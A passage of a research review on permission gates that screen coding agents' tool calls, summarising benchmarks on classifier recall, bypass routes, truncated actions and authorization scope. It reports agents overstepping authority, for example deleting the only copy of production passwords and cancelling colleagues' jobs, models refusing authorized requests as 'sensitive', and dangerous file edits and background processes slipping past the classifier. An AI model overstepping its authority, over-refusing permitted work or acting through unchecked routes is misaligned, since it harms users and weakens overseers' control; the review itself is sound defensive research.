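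The main results concern 23 rules that describe dangers and a model can judge from the tool call alone. Each model first received a one-sentence definition of every rule. The eight best models caught 85 to 90 per cent of the dangers, but they also flagged 12 to 32 per cent of clean actions, meaning those to which none of the 23 rules applied.

Many clean actions were interrupted largely because each action is checked against 23 rules, and one false alarm is enough to interrupt it. Jev 1.14 wrongly applied a rule in only 2.49 per cent of the cases where it did not fit. If these errors were independent, about 44 per cent of clean actions would be interrupted (1 − 0.9751²³). The measured share was lower, at 30.6 per cent, because several false alarms often fell on the same action.

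The short definitions also left gaps. The rule on permanent deletion did not specify whether it covered things that are easy to replace, such as a folder of downloaded packages. Claude Opus 5.5 then wrote examples and counterexamples for each rule, without access to the test calls. For this rule, it counted removing such a folder as deletion but excluded dry runs, moves to the trash and the removal of git branches, which has its own rule.

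With these longer rules, all 23 models still available caught more dangers, with gains of between 5.5 and 26.1 percentage points. Seven of them caught more than 98 per cent. Jev's results were typical of the best models:

| Jev 1.14 | One-sentence rules | With examples and counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers caught (recall), holdout | 89.3% | 98.2% |
| Clean actions interrupted, holdout | 30.6% (77 of 252) | 4.8% (12 of 252) |
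| Dangerous actions for which no correct alarm sounded, holdout | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| Dangers caught (recall), new scenarios | 84.6% | 95.6% |
| Clean actions interrupted, new scenarios | 25.0% (15 of 60) | 6.7% (4 of 60) |

The first and third rows differ because one action can pose several dangers. A command that reads a password and sends it outside breaks at least two rules, and the gate can still stop it even if the model detects only one violation.

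The strong models had lacked a statement of where each rule began and ended, and the improvement does not depend on matching particular commands. When Beno replaced every command and tool name in the examples with a general description, the ten strongest models moved by half a point or less, while six weaker models lost between 2 and 10 points. With a second set of examples, which GPT-6 wrote independently, Jev had a recall of 97.8 per cent.

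But part of the gain comes from telling the models which conventions the labellers had followed. Given only the one-sentence rule, a model could reasonably decide that removing a replaceable folder is not permanent deletion, but the test counts that as a miss. The labels also came from models, with limited human review, and the calls were invented. The 98.2 per cent measures how well Jev applied a written policy to clear cases, and real traffic could be harder.

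After the first experiments, Beno added 16 new scenarios with 320 calls. The longer rules raised recall for 22 of the 23 models and reduced interruptions for 21. Every model in the final comparison had already been run on these scenarios in an earlier round, so the scenarios were not a completely fresh test. Jev's recall of 95.6 per cent was lower than on the main holdout, but the rules worked on situations they had not been written for.

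A developer who thinks of the server problem can therefore write a rule about it and expect a good model to apply that rule from the next request, without retraining. The rule would need a definition, some examples (renting many servers at once, or a few very expensive ones) and some counterexamples (looking up prices, or renting one small server for a test).

The study does not test dangers that no rule covers. Its new scenarios put the same list of dangers in new situations, and none of the 28 rules concerns spending. The closest rule covers changes to live systems, which might not include renting new servers. If it doesn't, the study would have counted the 500-server command as a clean action and stopping it as an unnecessary interruption.

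### Tests that withhold whole categories

Researchers can measure how a model handles dangers it has no examples of by removing a category from its training data and testing the model on that category. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) did this for four randomly chosen topics, using a small classifier that labels users' prompts as safe or unsafe. On three of the four, the classifier did about as well as a version trained on all the data.

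This result is encouraging, but the classifier had one broad label, "unsafe", and many other kinds of unsafe prompt to learn it from. Harmful prompts on different topics share features, such as asking for help in hurting someone. The 500-server command shares few features with a deletion or a theft, and it looks much like the harmless rental of one server. The result supports using broad labels rather than narrow ones, because a classifier with only the labels "deletion" and "data theft" has no suitable label for a new danger, even if it learns what harmful actions have in common.

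*StepShield* (2026) reports a similar test on records of agents at work, including some agents that had gone beyond their instructions. One detector was a language model acting as a judge, with worked examples in its prompt. Removing all the examples of one category lowered its score for early detection by 0.02 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A detector made of fixed text patterns scored 0.07 lower on average in the corresponding comparison, and 0.14 lower for attacks through software suppliers. The judge's result is less impressive than it looks, because removing examples from the prompt does not remove what the model learned in training, which almost certainly included descriptions of such attacks.

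*ProGuard* (2025) comes closest to the problem of a missing label. The researchers removed half the categories from several lists of harms, then gave models unsafe content from both the removed and the remaining categories. The models had to decide whether each item belonged to a category still on the list and, if it didn't, name the missing category. Most had difficulty telling the two groups apart, although training for the task helped even fairly small models name plausible categories.

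So a model may correctly classify an unfamiliar harm as harmful but give it the wrong label. This matters little if the gate blocks everything with a dangerous label, but it matters more if the response depends on the label, for instance if the gate blocks data theft but only logs a deletion. None of the three tests covered the most important case here, a classifier that screens actions and was trained without one category of tool call.

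### Adding an "unknown" label

A developer could add a fifth label, "none of these". If the server command scored 1.5 for it, the probability of "safe" would fall from 69 to 49 per cent, and "none of these" would get 29 per cent. "Safe" would still be the most probable label, so the gate would need a separate rule, such as asking a person whenever "none of these" exceeds 20 per cent.

Training a classifier to catch these dangers requires examples, which are hard to find. A team can collect commands that fit none of its current labels, but only ones it has already thought of or met. The classifier learns to recognize those, and a new danger may not resemble them. A decision model needs no examples, but it has to judge what lies outside a list, which was hard for most models in *ProGuard*.

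Some evidence suggests that Jev computes a kind of "don't know" but leaves it out of its answers. In *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, Porcedda (2026) gave Jev 365 versions of 92 problems with known numerical answers, such as a statement with a 10.5 per cent chance of being true. Jev was off by 8 percentage points on average when asked for a single probability, and by 24 points when asked to choose between "true" and "false", where its errors followed a regular curve.

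Porcedda found that the curve fits a model with a hidden third answer, "uncertain", which Jev leaves out before it rescales the other two. In one example, the hidden probabilities are 0.400 for true, 0.367 for uncertain and 0.233 for false. Dropping the middle one gives

```
P(true) = 0.400 / (0.400 + 0.233) = 0.632
```

If a wrong decision carries a penalty of 100 and passing the case to a person carries a penalty of 45, then at a probability of 0.632 that the statement is true, acting on it has an expected penalty of 36.8. That is less than 45, so the software acts. When Porcedda's calculation keeps the uncertain share, passing the case on is the better choice.

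The hidden answer is a guess about how Jev works, based on the shape of a curve. The problem may not arise on more ordinary questions. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) tested the model on 37 datasets and found its choice probabilities well calibrated. In any case, doubting whether a statement is true is different from recognizing that a list lacks the right option. For example, Jev could rule out both deletion and theft for the server command with high confidence.

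The rest of the gate must also be able to handle an "unknown" verdict. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a gate with four verdicts: allow, warn, block and review. If the gate's software fails or its language-model judge is unreachable, the gate returns "review", which holds the action for a person or a second check instead of allowing it. But the judge examines only actions that the fixed rules mark "warn" or "review". If the rules allow an action because none of them mentions its danger, the judge never receives it.

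### Abstaining when the score is uncertain

A gate can also abstain, leaving the decision to a person or a slower model when the classifier's score falls in a middle range. If that range is 10 to 50 per cent, the gate would hold the server command in the first example, where the dangerous labels add up to 31 per cent. After the extra training, they add up to only 2 per cent, so the gate would allow the command.

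Abstention therefore depends on the classifier being unsure when it is wrong. Lan and colleagues sent the cases a classifier was least sure about to a language model for review, then sent more and more until the combined system missed no more than 1 per cent of attacks. With each of the three classifiers they tested, they had to send more than 91.8 per cent of all inputs for review, because the attacks that the classifier confidently missed were sent last.

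Even then the system blocked 41 to 46 per cent of the harmless texts, because the researchers had set the reviewer to put avoiding misses ahead of almost everything else. Attacks made up 88 per cent of the data, so the share of ordinary traffic that a gate would have to send on could be quite different. But sending on only a narrow middle range would clearly not have caught most of the missed attacks.

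Using labelled examples to choose the range makes abstention more reliable for dangers like those in the examples. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) uses a statistical test to find thresholds that keep a chosen kind of error within a set limit, and defaults to the cautious answer elsewhere. But a team with no examples of runaway spending can't set a threshold for it this way.

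### Detecting unfamiliar commands

A separate detector can measure how much a command differs from those in the training data, rather than how dangerous it is. An encoder turns each command into a vector, and the detector can hold any command whose vector is too far from the nearest known ones. Another measure uses the sum of the exponentials of the classifier's scores, which softmax divides by and then discards. The sum is 10.8 for the server command, but would be about 2,984 for a familiar safe command with a "safe" score of 8.0 and the same other scores. Both methods need the classifier's internal numbers, which a hosted model such as Jev does not return.

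Unfamiliar commands are often harmless. A new project brings new tools, folder names and servers, and the detector would hold many commands that use them on the first day. Li found a related effect in tests of injection detection. A general language model's false alarm rate rose from 3.3 to 25 per cent when harmless search queries appeared in the output of an email tool, where they looked out of place. The same model raised no false alarms on harmless passages of a kind that normally appears in tool output.

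A dangerous command can also look familiar. If the training data contain many commands to rent one or two servers, the command to rent 500 differs from them only in the number. Its vector may lie very close to theirs, in which case the detector would let it pass. The detector is better suited to catching unfamiliar tools and syntax than an ordinary command with a dangerously large quantity.

### Holding whatever the gate does not recognize as safe

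All these remedies look for signs of trouble. A default-deny gate instead holds every action unless there is a positive reason to allow it. Beno's rule list offers a start on such a gate, since four of its 28 rules describe permitted actions, such as commands that only read data or pushes to one named repository. These rules apply only if the entire action fits the description. The 500-server command matches none of them, so a default-deny gate would hold it even though nobody had thought about spending.

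But those four rules do not cover running a test suite or installing a package either. Each such routine action would need its own rule, or a person would have to approve it. Adding a "safe" label to a classifier does not solve this by itself, because under softmax a command can be labelled "safe" only because the other labels fit worse. The label has to describe something definite, such as "only reads files inside the project".

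Li measured the cost of a milder version, in which Jev released a request only if it put the chance of harm below 10 per cent, and a language model reviewed the rest. The language model still had to review 65.6 per cent of the requests. Including Jev's price, this cost only 4.3 per cent less than having the language model review everything, though the released requests avoided a wait of several seconds. With Laya in place of Jev, the language model would have had to review 99.3 per cent of the requests to avoid extra misses.

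When the gate blocks actions instead of passing them on, the agent completes fewer tasks. Ray put a small language model in front of an agent's tool calls on AgentDojo, with a threshold so strict that it blocked 78 per cent of them. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but the share of tasks the agent completed also fell, from 25 to 18 per cent. In one group of 560 runs, no attack succeeded with or without the gate, yet the gate blocked 85 per cent of the calls and cut completed tasks from 26 to 16 per cent.

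A team can end up with such a gate merely by asking for a guarantee. Ray tested a method that sets the threshold from the scores of *n* known violations. It sorts them from lowest to highest and places the threshold at position *k*:

```
k = (n + 1) × target miss rate, rounded down
```

With 17 known violations and a target of 5 per cent, the position of the cutoff score is 18 × 0.05 = 0.9, which rounds down to zero. No score has that position, so the gate blocks everything. This happened with all 23 models in the test, and avoiding it requires at least 19 known violations. Even with thousands, the guarantee applies only if future violations resemble the known ones, so it does not cover a new kind of danger.

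Sending held actions to people means more prompts, which would probably add to approval fatigue. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (2026) warns that the burden of review can lead developers to choose weaker protection even when they know the risks. It proposes letting the rest of a task continue while one action waits for approval. The agent could go on improving its code while the user considers the 500 servers, so holding the action would disrupt less work and the gate would stay just as strict.

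For some harms, a fixed limit works better than any label. Ray proves that a gate can enforce a spending cap exactly by keeping a running total and refusing any action that would push the total over the cap, if it can reliably read the amount of each action. With a cap of $200 an hour, the gate would refuse the server command regardless of the classifier's scores. Someone still has to think of protecting money, but they don't have to predict which command will spend it or why. Harms that can't be reliably measured as a number, such as an embarrassing message to a customer, still need a rule or a person's judgement.

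## Does the classifier see the whole action?

The classifier received the full command to rent 500 servers. But some dangerous actions never reach it, and others arrive with the dangerous part missing, so even a more accurate classifier would miss them.

### Actions that take another route

Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without asking the classifier. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what gets through this way. Their independent test, mentioned earlier, found a miss rate of 81 per cent.

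The AmPermBench benchmark has 128 tasks. In each, a user asks an agent to delete old git branches, cancel stale jobs on a shared cluster, restart unhealthy services or delete old files from cloud storage. Each of these four kinds of task has 32 versions, which differ in how clear the request is, how many targets it might cover and how important the system is. In the job-cancelling tasks, the user's request ranges from naming the job to saying only that a stale job "could use attention". A fixed policy determines which targets the user has authorized, based on details such as the ticket number and the owner. Cancelling any other job counts as dangerous, even if the command looks routine.

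The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked in isolated containers with imitation command-line tools and files that recorded the state of the jobs and services. It attempted 253 state-changing actions. Another Claude model compared each action with the authorized targets, and a human who checked a sample of 50 verdicts agreed with 44.

| | Dangerous, blocked | Dangerous, allowed | Acceptable, blocked | Acceptable, allowed |
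|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened by the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| File edits, not screened | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| All actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

The gate missed 115 of the 142 dangerous actions, or 81 per cent, and blocked 20 per cent of the acceptable ones. It did not screen 93 edits, which made up 36.8 per cent of all actions, and more than half of those edits went beyond what the user had authorized. In the paper's example, the gate blocks a command to cancel the wrong job but allows an edit that removes the same job from `jobs.json`.

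When the agent could not find the usual program for a task, it edited the state file directly, but it was not trying to evade the gate. Of the 51 dangerous edits, 49 came from the storage tasks, where the gate missed 93 per cent of dangerous actions. In the branch tasks, the agent used only git commands, which all went to the classifier, and the gate still missed 77 per cent of dangerous actions.

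Screening the edits would have helped only a little. The classifier missed 70 per cent of the dangerous actions it received. At that rate, it would have caught about 15 of the 51 dangerous edits, lowering the overall miss rate from 81 to 70 per cent. It would also have blocked about 13 of the 42 acceptable edits.

The benchmark's design also made file edits unusually powerful. Deleting a line from a local file does not normally stop a job on a real cluster, so 36.8 per cent is a poor estimate of the share of consequential actions that bypass the classifier in everyday work. But some projects contain files that control live systems, such as a description of a company's servers that other software puts into effect. Anthropic exempted project files because developers can review the edits later, but later review is little help if the change has already taken effect. *Shall We Approve?* (2026),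 which compared auto mode with other ways of approving actions, reports that the exemption was still in place in October 2026.

Developers have a reason to exempt some actions from the classifier, which can mistake harmless ones for attacks. *Parallax* (2026) describes a gate whose classifier had learned to recognize the text of prompt injections. When the classifier screened every type of action, the gate blocked 18 of 50 ordinary development actions. In 14 of those cases, the classifier had labelled a harmless file operation, email or web request as an attack with full confidence. The developers then exempted these types of action from the classifier and sent them to a second check that considers their context, and the gate blocked none of the 50.

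### Commands without the facts behind them

Auto mode's classifier received and allowed 64 dangerous actions. Often the command didn't include the fact needed to judge it, such as whose job it would cancel. The agent can look this up, but auto mode withholds tool results from the classifier.

Ji and colleagues found signs that the classifier relied on how sweeping a command looked. The gate missed 94 per cent of dangerous actions when the request named a single target and 78 per cent when it covered a wide range. A command that deletes one branch looks routine even if the branch belongs to a colleague. However, the storage tasks account for part of this difference, and the pattern was weaker within single kinds of task.

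The miss rate was lower on high-impact systems, such as a production queue, than on low-impact ones (75 against 88 per cent), but the false-block rate was much higher (35 against 9 per cent). Much of that change looks like the effect of a stricter threshold. The gate made little difference over whole tasks. The agent completed 32.8 per cent of them safely with auto mode and 29.7 per cent with no gate.

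Some gates do receive the missing facts. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reran the AmPermBench tasks on three products. It notes that the checker in OpenAI's Codex receives shortened tool results and can run read-only queries. The checker in Qwen Code, another coding agent, receives no tool results, and neither does auto mode's.

### Where a gate sits

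A gate can sit in the harness, in a gateway (a separate program that relays requests from the harness to tools on other servers), or in the kernel (the core of the operating system, which handles programs' access to files and the network). *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and shows which of them a check in each position would cover.

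A basic gateway reliably covers one of the 15 paths, a harness's own permission check covers five, and a check in the kernel could cover 13. Five paths escape every check outside the kernel. One is a process that keeps running after the tool call that started it ends. The harness can check the call, but not what the process does afterwards. Another is a task the agent hands to a scheduler to run later.

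The researchers then replayed the same 15 actions under each arrangement while a sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. Seven were tool calls to servers, and the other eight included writing files directly, starting processes and opening network connections. A gateway and a harness check, used together, screened all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. Combining the two gave the gate more information about the tool calls but didn't let it check any more actions.

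ActPlane, a control inside the kernel, checked seven of the other eight actions but none of the tool calls. Together, ActPlane and the harness check would have left only one action unchecked, a type of network message that ActPlane does not yet cover.

A classifier in the kernel would check more actions but have less information about each one. The kernel's records show that a process opened a certain file, but not which tool call led to it, what the user had asked for or what data the process sent. They also include activity from programs unrelated to the agent.

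The replayed actions used only four of the 15 paths, and the results for the other 11 come from analysis. No language model took part, so the experiment can't show how often agents use the uncovered paths. An action counted as checked if it went through a checkpoint, whether or not the checkpoint's decision was right.

### Actions cut short

The classifier may receive only part of an action. Agents often write a whole script or file in one tool call, which can be longer than the classifier accepts. If the harness passes on only the beginning, the rest still runs, unscreened. For example, the last line of a long database update might delete a table of customers. The classifier receives only the thousands of harmless lines before it and correctly labels them safe.

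Beno measured this effect by keeping only the first 16 KiB (roughly 16,000 characters of English text) of each action. Of the 21 models tested, 19 lost between 9 and 39 percentage points of recall. Given the longer rules, which include examples, ten models caught every danger in the full actions but only 65.2 per cent in the shortened ones. Because all ten fell to the same figure, the missing text is a much more likely cause than any weakness in the models, and switching between them would not have helped.

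The test included only 20 long actions, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Long actions may also be more common in real work than in Beno's data. He aimed for 55 per cent of the test calls to be under one kilobyte, based on transcripts of his own agents, but 75 per cent were.

This kind of miss is easier to prevent than most, because the harness can detect when an action is too long for the classifier. Beno's product sends such actions to a model that accepts longer inputs. A gate without such a model could hold the action for a person to review instead of judging the whole action by its first part.

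### Harm spread over several steps

Sometimes the classifier sees each action in full, but the danger comes from their combination. Suppose an agent copies customers' addresses into a spreadsheet, saves the spreadsheet in a folder of reports and emails the folder to a supplier. Each action could be part of ordinary work, and the last one shows only the folder's name. If the gate screens each action separately, there is no good reason for it to block any of them.

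*AgentHazard* (2026) tested whether classifiers recognize harmful tasks that have been split into steps. The classifiers read the instructions for the steps but did not observe an agent carrying them out. Given only the first step, none flagged more than 5 per cent of the tasks. Given all the steps together, Llama-Guard-3-8B flagged 27 per cent, and three versions of Qwen3Guard flagged 15 to 17 per cent. The largest Qwen3Guard has about 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the paper suggests that the weak results come from the training data rather than the size of the model. Even a classifier that sees every step can miss the harm if it has not learned to connect them.

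A gate can also keep its own record of the session. *NEXUS* (2026) describes a gate that tracks which sensitive items the session has exposed, which permissions the agent has accumulated, how often it has repeated an unsafe attempt and how much it has spent. In the email example, this record could show that the agent had already handled customer data, which the final call does not reveal.

The NEXUS researchers wrote 120 test sessions, 95 of which led up to a harmful step. Without the record, the gate caught none of the harmful steps. With it, the gate caught all 95 and blocked none of the 25 harmless sessions. This is good evidence that the gate had failed for lack of information rather than poor judgement. But the record's contents closely match the kinds of harm in the test, such as data theft across several steps and gradual increases in privilege, so the perfect score is little evidence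 that the gate would catch harms the designers did not foresee. With only 25 harmless sessions, even a gate that wrongly blocked 11 per cent of such sessions would have about a one in twenty chance of allowing all 25.

Most tests of gates would not reveal this weakness. AgentTrust, the gate that Yang describes, includes a tracker for seven known sequences, such as collecting sensitive data and later sending it out. Turning the tracker off did not change the miss rate on either of Yang's two test sets, which total 930 scenarios. Each scenario is a single action, and the test clears the history before the next one. A gate with no memory can therefore score as well on these sets as one that tracks the whole session.

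The check also has to run before each step. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) points out that a verdict on a finished session comes too late to stop an email the agent has already sent. But rereading the whole session at every step takes a lot of compute. If each of 50 steps adds 500 tokens, a gate that rereads everything processes 637,500 tokens in total, compared with 25,000 for one that reads only the newest step.

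Yang's language-model judge reads only the new material and a summary of its previous verdict, which saved 87 per cent of the tokens in simulated sessions of 50 steps. However, the summary could omit a detail from an early step that becomes important later. Auto mode instead gives its classifier the earlier tool calls along with the new one. The classifier can then connect the steps, but it still doesn't see their results.

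### Protection that does not need the classifier

Some protections apply at the target of an action, so they work whichever route the action takes. If an agent's account on a shared cluster can cancel only its own user's jobs, the cluster will refuse to cancel a colleague's job whether the request comes from a shell command, a script or a background process. This restriction is an example of least privilege, the security principle that each program gets only the access it needs. A related principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access.

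A network block can work the same way. In one arrangement that Toyoda and colleagues tested, two direct network connections bypassed the gateway, so no policy evaluated them. A separate block on outgoing traffic stopped both, and the kernel sensor confirmed this.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined three benchmarks for agents that handle customer service, assist drivers and manage medical records. It found that fixed checks in ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules that applied to the agents' behaviour, or 74 per cent. All but five of the 93 needed only a simple check, such as comparing the name on a ticket with the user's. In one benchmark, an agent can cancel a flight that the passenger has already taken, because the rule against it appears only in the prompt. A check in the cancellation tool would prevent this.

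When the rules were only in the prompt, agents violated enforceable rules in 20 to 78 per cent of tasks. Moving the rules into code prevented a large class of these violations. The agents also completed at least as many tasks as before, likely partly because each refusal gave them feedback.

These agents had a limited set of tools and a known range of tasks, and a language model wrote the rules for the medical agent. A coding agent with a shell can do far more. Hong and colleagues also reviewed 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents and found none with general rules precise enough to verify, so the 74 per cent figure may not hold for coding agents.

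Rules that only match dangerous wording are much weaker. Yang tested a list of 50 patterns that never blocked a safe action but missed 88 per cent of the dangerous ones in one test set. If such a list checks only the calls that reach the classifier, it also misses any action that bypasses the classifier.

Sandboxes and narrow permissions have limits too. All 51 dangerous edits in AmPermBench were inside the project folder, where a sandbox normally lets the agent write. Making the state files read-only would have blocked those edits, but also the 42 acceptable ones. A sandbox also lets data leave through any permitted connection, as in the Cowork case.

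Another approach is to judge an action by what it changed, as the gate in *Shall We Approve?* does. This can reveal a deleted file even if the command's wording didn't indicate a deletion. The harness around the gate undoes a command that the gate refuses, but it can't take back an email or recover data that has already left the machine.

Fixed checks also can't settle questions of interpretation. One rule in Hong and colleagues' set tells an agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code could lock the compensation tool until the customer types the word "compensation", but then a customer who asked for some money back would get nothing. The request to "clean up old branches" is also open to interpretation. If the developer's account can delete branches on both the laptop and the server, the credentials and sandbox don't show which ones the developer meant.

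## Why can the same command be safe for one user and forbidden for another?

Alex works on a team that keeps its experiment results in shared storage. Alex asks an agent to "delete the stale artifacts for tickets 200 to 240", where artifacts are the files that experiments leave behind. The agent proposes this command:

```
rm -r /shared/artifacts/exp-0217
```

A team member asks an agent to delete a folder that belongs to a colleague, Priya. Team members may delete only their own artifacts, so the gate should block the command. If Priya asks for the same cleanup, the gate should allow it. The command and its effect on the disk are identical in both cases, but the two users are authorized to delete different artifacts.

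This invented example is based on a case in *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents*, in which a gate approved deleting another user's artifact, then blocked the same deletion once the request limited the cleanup to the requester's own artifacts.

### What the command leaves out

A gate that receives only the command gives it the same score for Alex and for Priya, so it blocks both or allows both. Suppose testers collect many such pairs and the gate blocks a share *b* of them. It then wrongly blocks a share *b* of the permitted commands and misses a share 1 − *b* of the forbidden ones:

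```
miss rate + false-block rate = (1 - b) + b = 1
```

Changing the classifier's threshold to block fewer safe commands also lets more forbidden ones through, and using a more capable model doesn't avoid this tradeoff. Adding a label such as "deletes a colleague's files" doesn't help either, because the command doesn't show whose files they are.

To tell the two cases apart, the gate needs a fact about the target (Priya owns `exp-0217`) and a rule about the user (Alex may delete only Alex's own artifacts). Ownership alone isn't enough, because Priya may have asked Alex to clear out her old results, and the gate can't apply the rule unless it can identify the folder's owner. A classifier with fixed labels such as "within the task" and "outside the task" can still distinguish the cases, but only if its input includes both the owner and the rule.

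*Same Action, Different Justification* tested three language models on matched pairs of identical actions. The models received only the tool's name, the target and the parameters. They could tell the two actions in a pair apart when the user's intent was visible, but scored near zero on pairs that differed only in how much authority one party had delegated to another.

Models do much better when they receive the rules and the evidence. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, placed each of 50 operations in four situations, two where it was allowed and two where it was forbidden. For example, a refund is allowed while a manager's delegation is active but forbidden after the manager withdraws it. They tested eight guardrails on 160 of these situations, half of which made the operation forbidden. The two that made no mistakes were Qwen3.5-27B, a general language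 model, and GPT-OSS Safeguard, which is built to apply written policies.

Qwen3Guard, whose fixed labels describe harmful content, allowed all 80 permitted requests but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. Its two error rates add up to 90 per cent, which is little better than the 100 per cent expected from a gate that ignores permission. Its labels, like Llama Guard's, worked poorly for judging whether a request was permitted.

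The perfect scores did not hold on harder cases. Jing and colleagues also tested the models on 1,215 requests from public examples of access-control software, where permission can pass through several steps. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one request and wrongly denied ten. The wrong approval let a user called Bob view a folder because he owned a document inside it. Safeguard wrongly denied 174 of the 767 permitted requests. Adding Safeguard as a second check after Qwen3.5-27B removed the one wrong approval but blocked another 171 permitted requests.

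### Three coding agents with the rules left unstated

Real requests rarely come with the rules attached. The researchers behind *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on the 128 AmPermBench tasks, whose requests deliberately leave the scope unclear, and on 244 prompt injection cases. They recorded every action that reached each product's gate and compared its targets with the benchmark's list of permitted ones. On the AmPermBench tasks, the gates made these errors:

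| | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The two error rates add up to 91 per cent for Claude Code, 103 for Codex and 111 for Qwen Code. A gate whose decisions were unrelated to authorization would average 100. Codex and Qwen Code blocked authorized actions slightly more often than out-of-scope ones, though none of the differences was statistically significant.

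The table can't be used to rank the products, because each gate judged only its own agent's actions. Claude Code's agent proposed 24 out-of-scope actions and Codex's proposed 84, and one set may have been harder to judge than the other. The prompt injection cases measured only false blocks, so the miss rates don't cover attacks.

Agents almost never proposed an out-of-scope action when the request named its target. When the request described a range of tickets without the word "my", between 31 and 75 per cent of requests led to at least one out-of-scope action. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found a similar pattern in 69 families of server and deployment tasks. Agents mostly acted despite vague instructions, and 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs crossed at least one boundary. Uncertainty about the target was the most harmful, and agents were barely more cautious when there were signs that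 an action could affect many things.

The researchers then checked what information each gate would have needed. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor any earlier tool output. These rules limited the work to one owner, one software component or one environment, such as the development servers.

### Why stronger models and more facts did not help

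A stronger model can't apply a rule that the gate lacks. When the researchers sent the recorded actions to a stronger model from each vendor, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's rose from 25 to 26 out of 35.

Claude Code was only an apparent exception. Its misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24 when Claude Opus 5.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 5, but only because the gate now blocked most actions. Opus refused every one of the 197 requests that reached the gate's second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action if its gate returns no verdict. On the prompt injection cases, false blocks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224 authorized actions.

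When a gate blocks by default, a count of blocked actions can hide the model's failure to return a usable verdict. In one of Jing and colleagues' tests, a small model had to fill in a detailed review form. The gate blocked all 80 forbidden requests, 58 of them because the model had not returned a usable verdict, and let through only 10 of the 80 permitted requests. When the software forced the model to produce a valid form, the gate still blocked every forbidden request but let through 71 of the permitted ones.

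More facts did not help much either. The authorization-scope study gave nine models, in ten settings, the same 143 out-of-scope actions and 84 authorized ones. It varied what the models knew about the targets and whether the request contained a scope statement. One such statement permitted deleting only artifacts in the development environment that belonged to alex and to the `auth` component. The table shows the average share of out-of-scope actions that the models approved:

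| Information besides the request and the agent's commands | Original request | Request with scope statement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 9% |
| Tool outputs | 62% | 2% |
| Tool outputs and each target's current owner, status and so on | 59% | 1% |

In the column for the original request, the extra facts barely changed the average miss rate. A model given the fact that Priya owns the folder still can't determine whether Alex may delete it. But results varied by model. With all the facts, Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate fell from 80 to 56 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36 to 53. The facts did reduce false blocks, from 25 to 16 per cent, perhaps because they confirmed that a target was a stale job or an old artifact.

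The same facts became useful once the request contained the rule. The effect was largest for commands that cancel a job by its number, because the number shows neither the job's owner nor its component. Models missed 55 per cent of the out-of-scope cancellations with the original request, 60 per cent with the rule alone, and 4 per cent with both the rule and the tool outputs. Auto mode withholds tool outputs from its classifier to protect against injection, which makes it harder for the classifier to judge whether these commands are permitted.

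### What happened when the request stated the rules

The products' own gates also improved when the researchers added the scope statements. These figures come from new decisions on the recorded actions, so the starting values differ from the earlier ones.

| | Misses, original request | Misses, with scope statement | False blocks, original request | False blocks, with scope statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
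| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The scope statements reduced both kinds of error because they gave the gates a basis for distinguishing the two groups of actions. Changing the threshold could not have reduced both. Beno reported the same two reductions after giving decision models examples of what each rule did and did not cover.

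The agents' behaviour changed even more than the gates' did. When the three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the scope statements, none proposed an action labelled out of scope. The share of tasks that ended in exactly the right state rose from 25 to 94 per cent for Claude Code, from 34 to 99 for Codex and from 21 to 49 for Qwen Code. Qwen Code often lost time on file writes that its gate refused.

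Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, report a similar effect with the gates turned off. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that holds two pieces of rubbish, two project files and `.env.old`, the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four agents tested deleted the passwords. Across paired scenarios, Claude Code overstepped in none of the runs when the prompt stated what the user consented to, and in 17.1 per cent when the researchers removed that passage.

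Qu and colleagues treat this as a warning to test designers. An agent that reads the limits in its prompt only has to follow them, which is easier than working them out. The same caution applies to the scope statements, which the researchers derived from the benchmark's answer key. Those statements were complete and correct, but a real user's instructions may be incomplete or wrong.

Models can also refuse legitimate work even when they have the right information. In *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models as agents on 135 pairs of identical requests, one authorized and one not. A model passed a pair only if it carried out the authorized request and declined the other. When nothing distinguished the two requests, the models passed 5.8 per cent of pairs through random variation in their answers. They passed 49 per cent when given a list of the user's permissions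 and a label showing who had written each document.

Even then the models failed to complete 37 per cent of the authorized requests. The most common stated reason was that the material was sensitive ("this is HR data"), although the list permitted the action. The models were reacting to the kind of data, much as a classifier with a "sensitive data" label would. Siu and colleagues calculated that a perfect gate would raise the pass rate only to 63 per cent, because a gate can stop an action but can't make an agent perform one. The 37 per cent failure rate is worse than the gates' false-block rates of 2 to 3 per cent, but these models were acting as agents and dated from the spring of 2026.

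### Consent that does not cover the action

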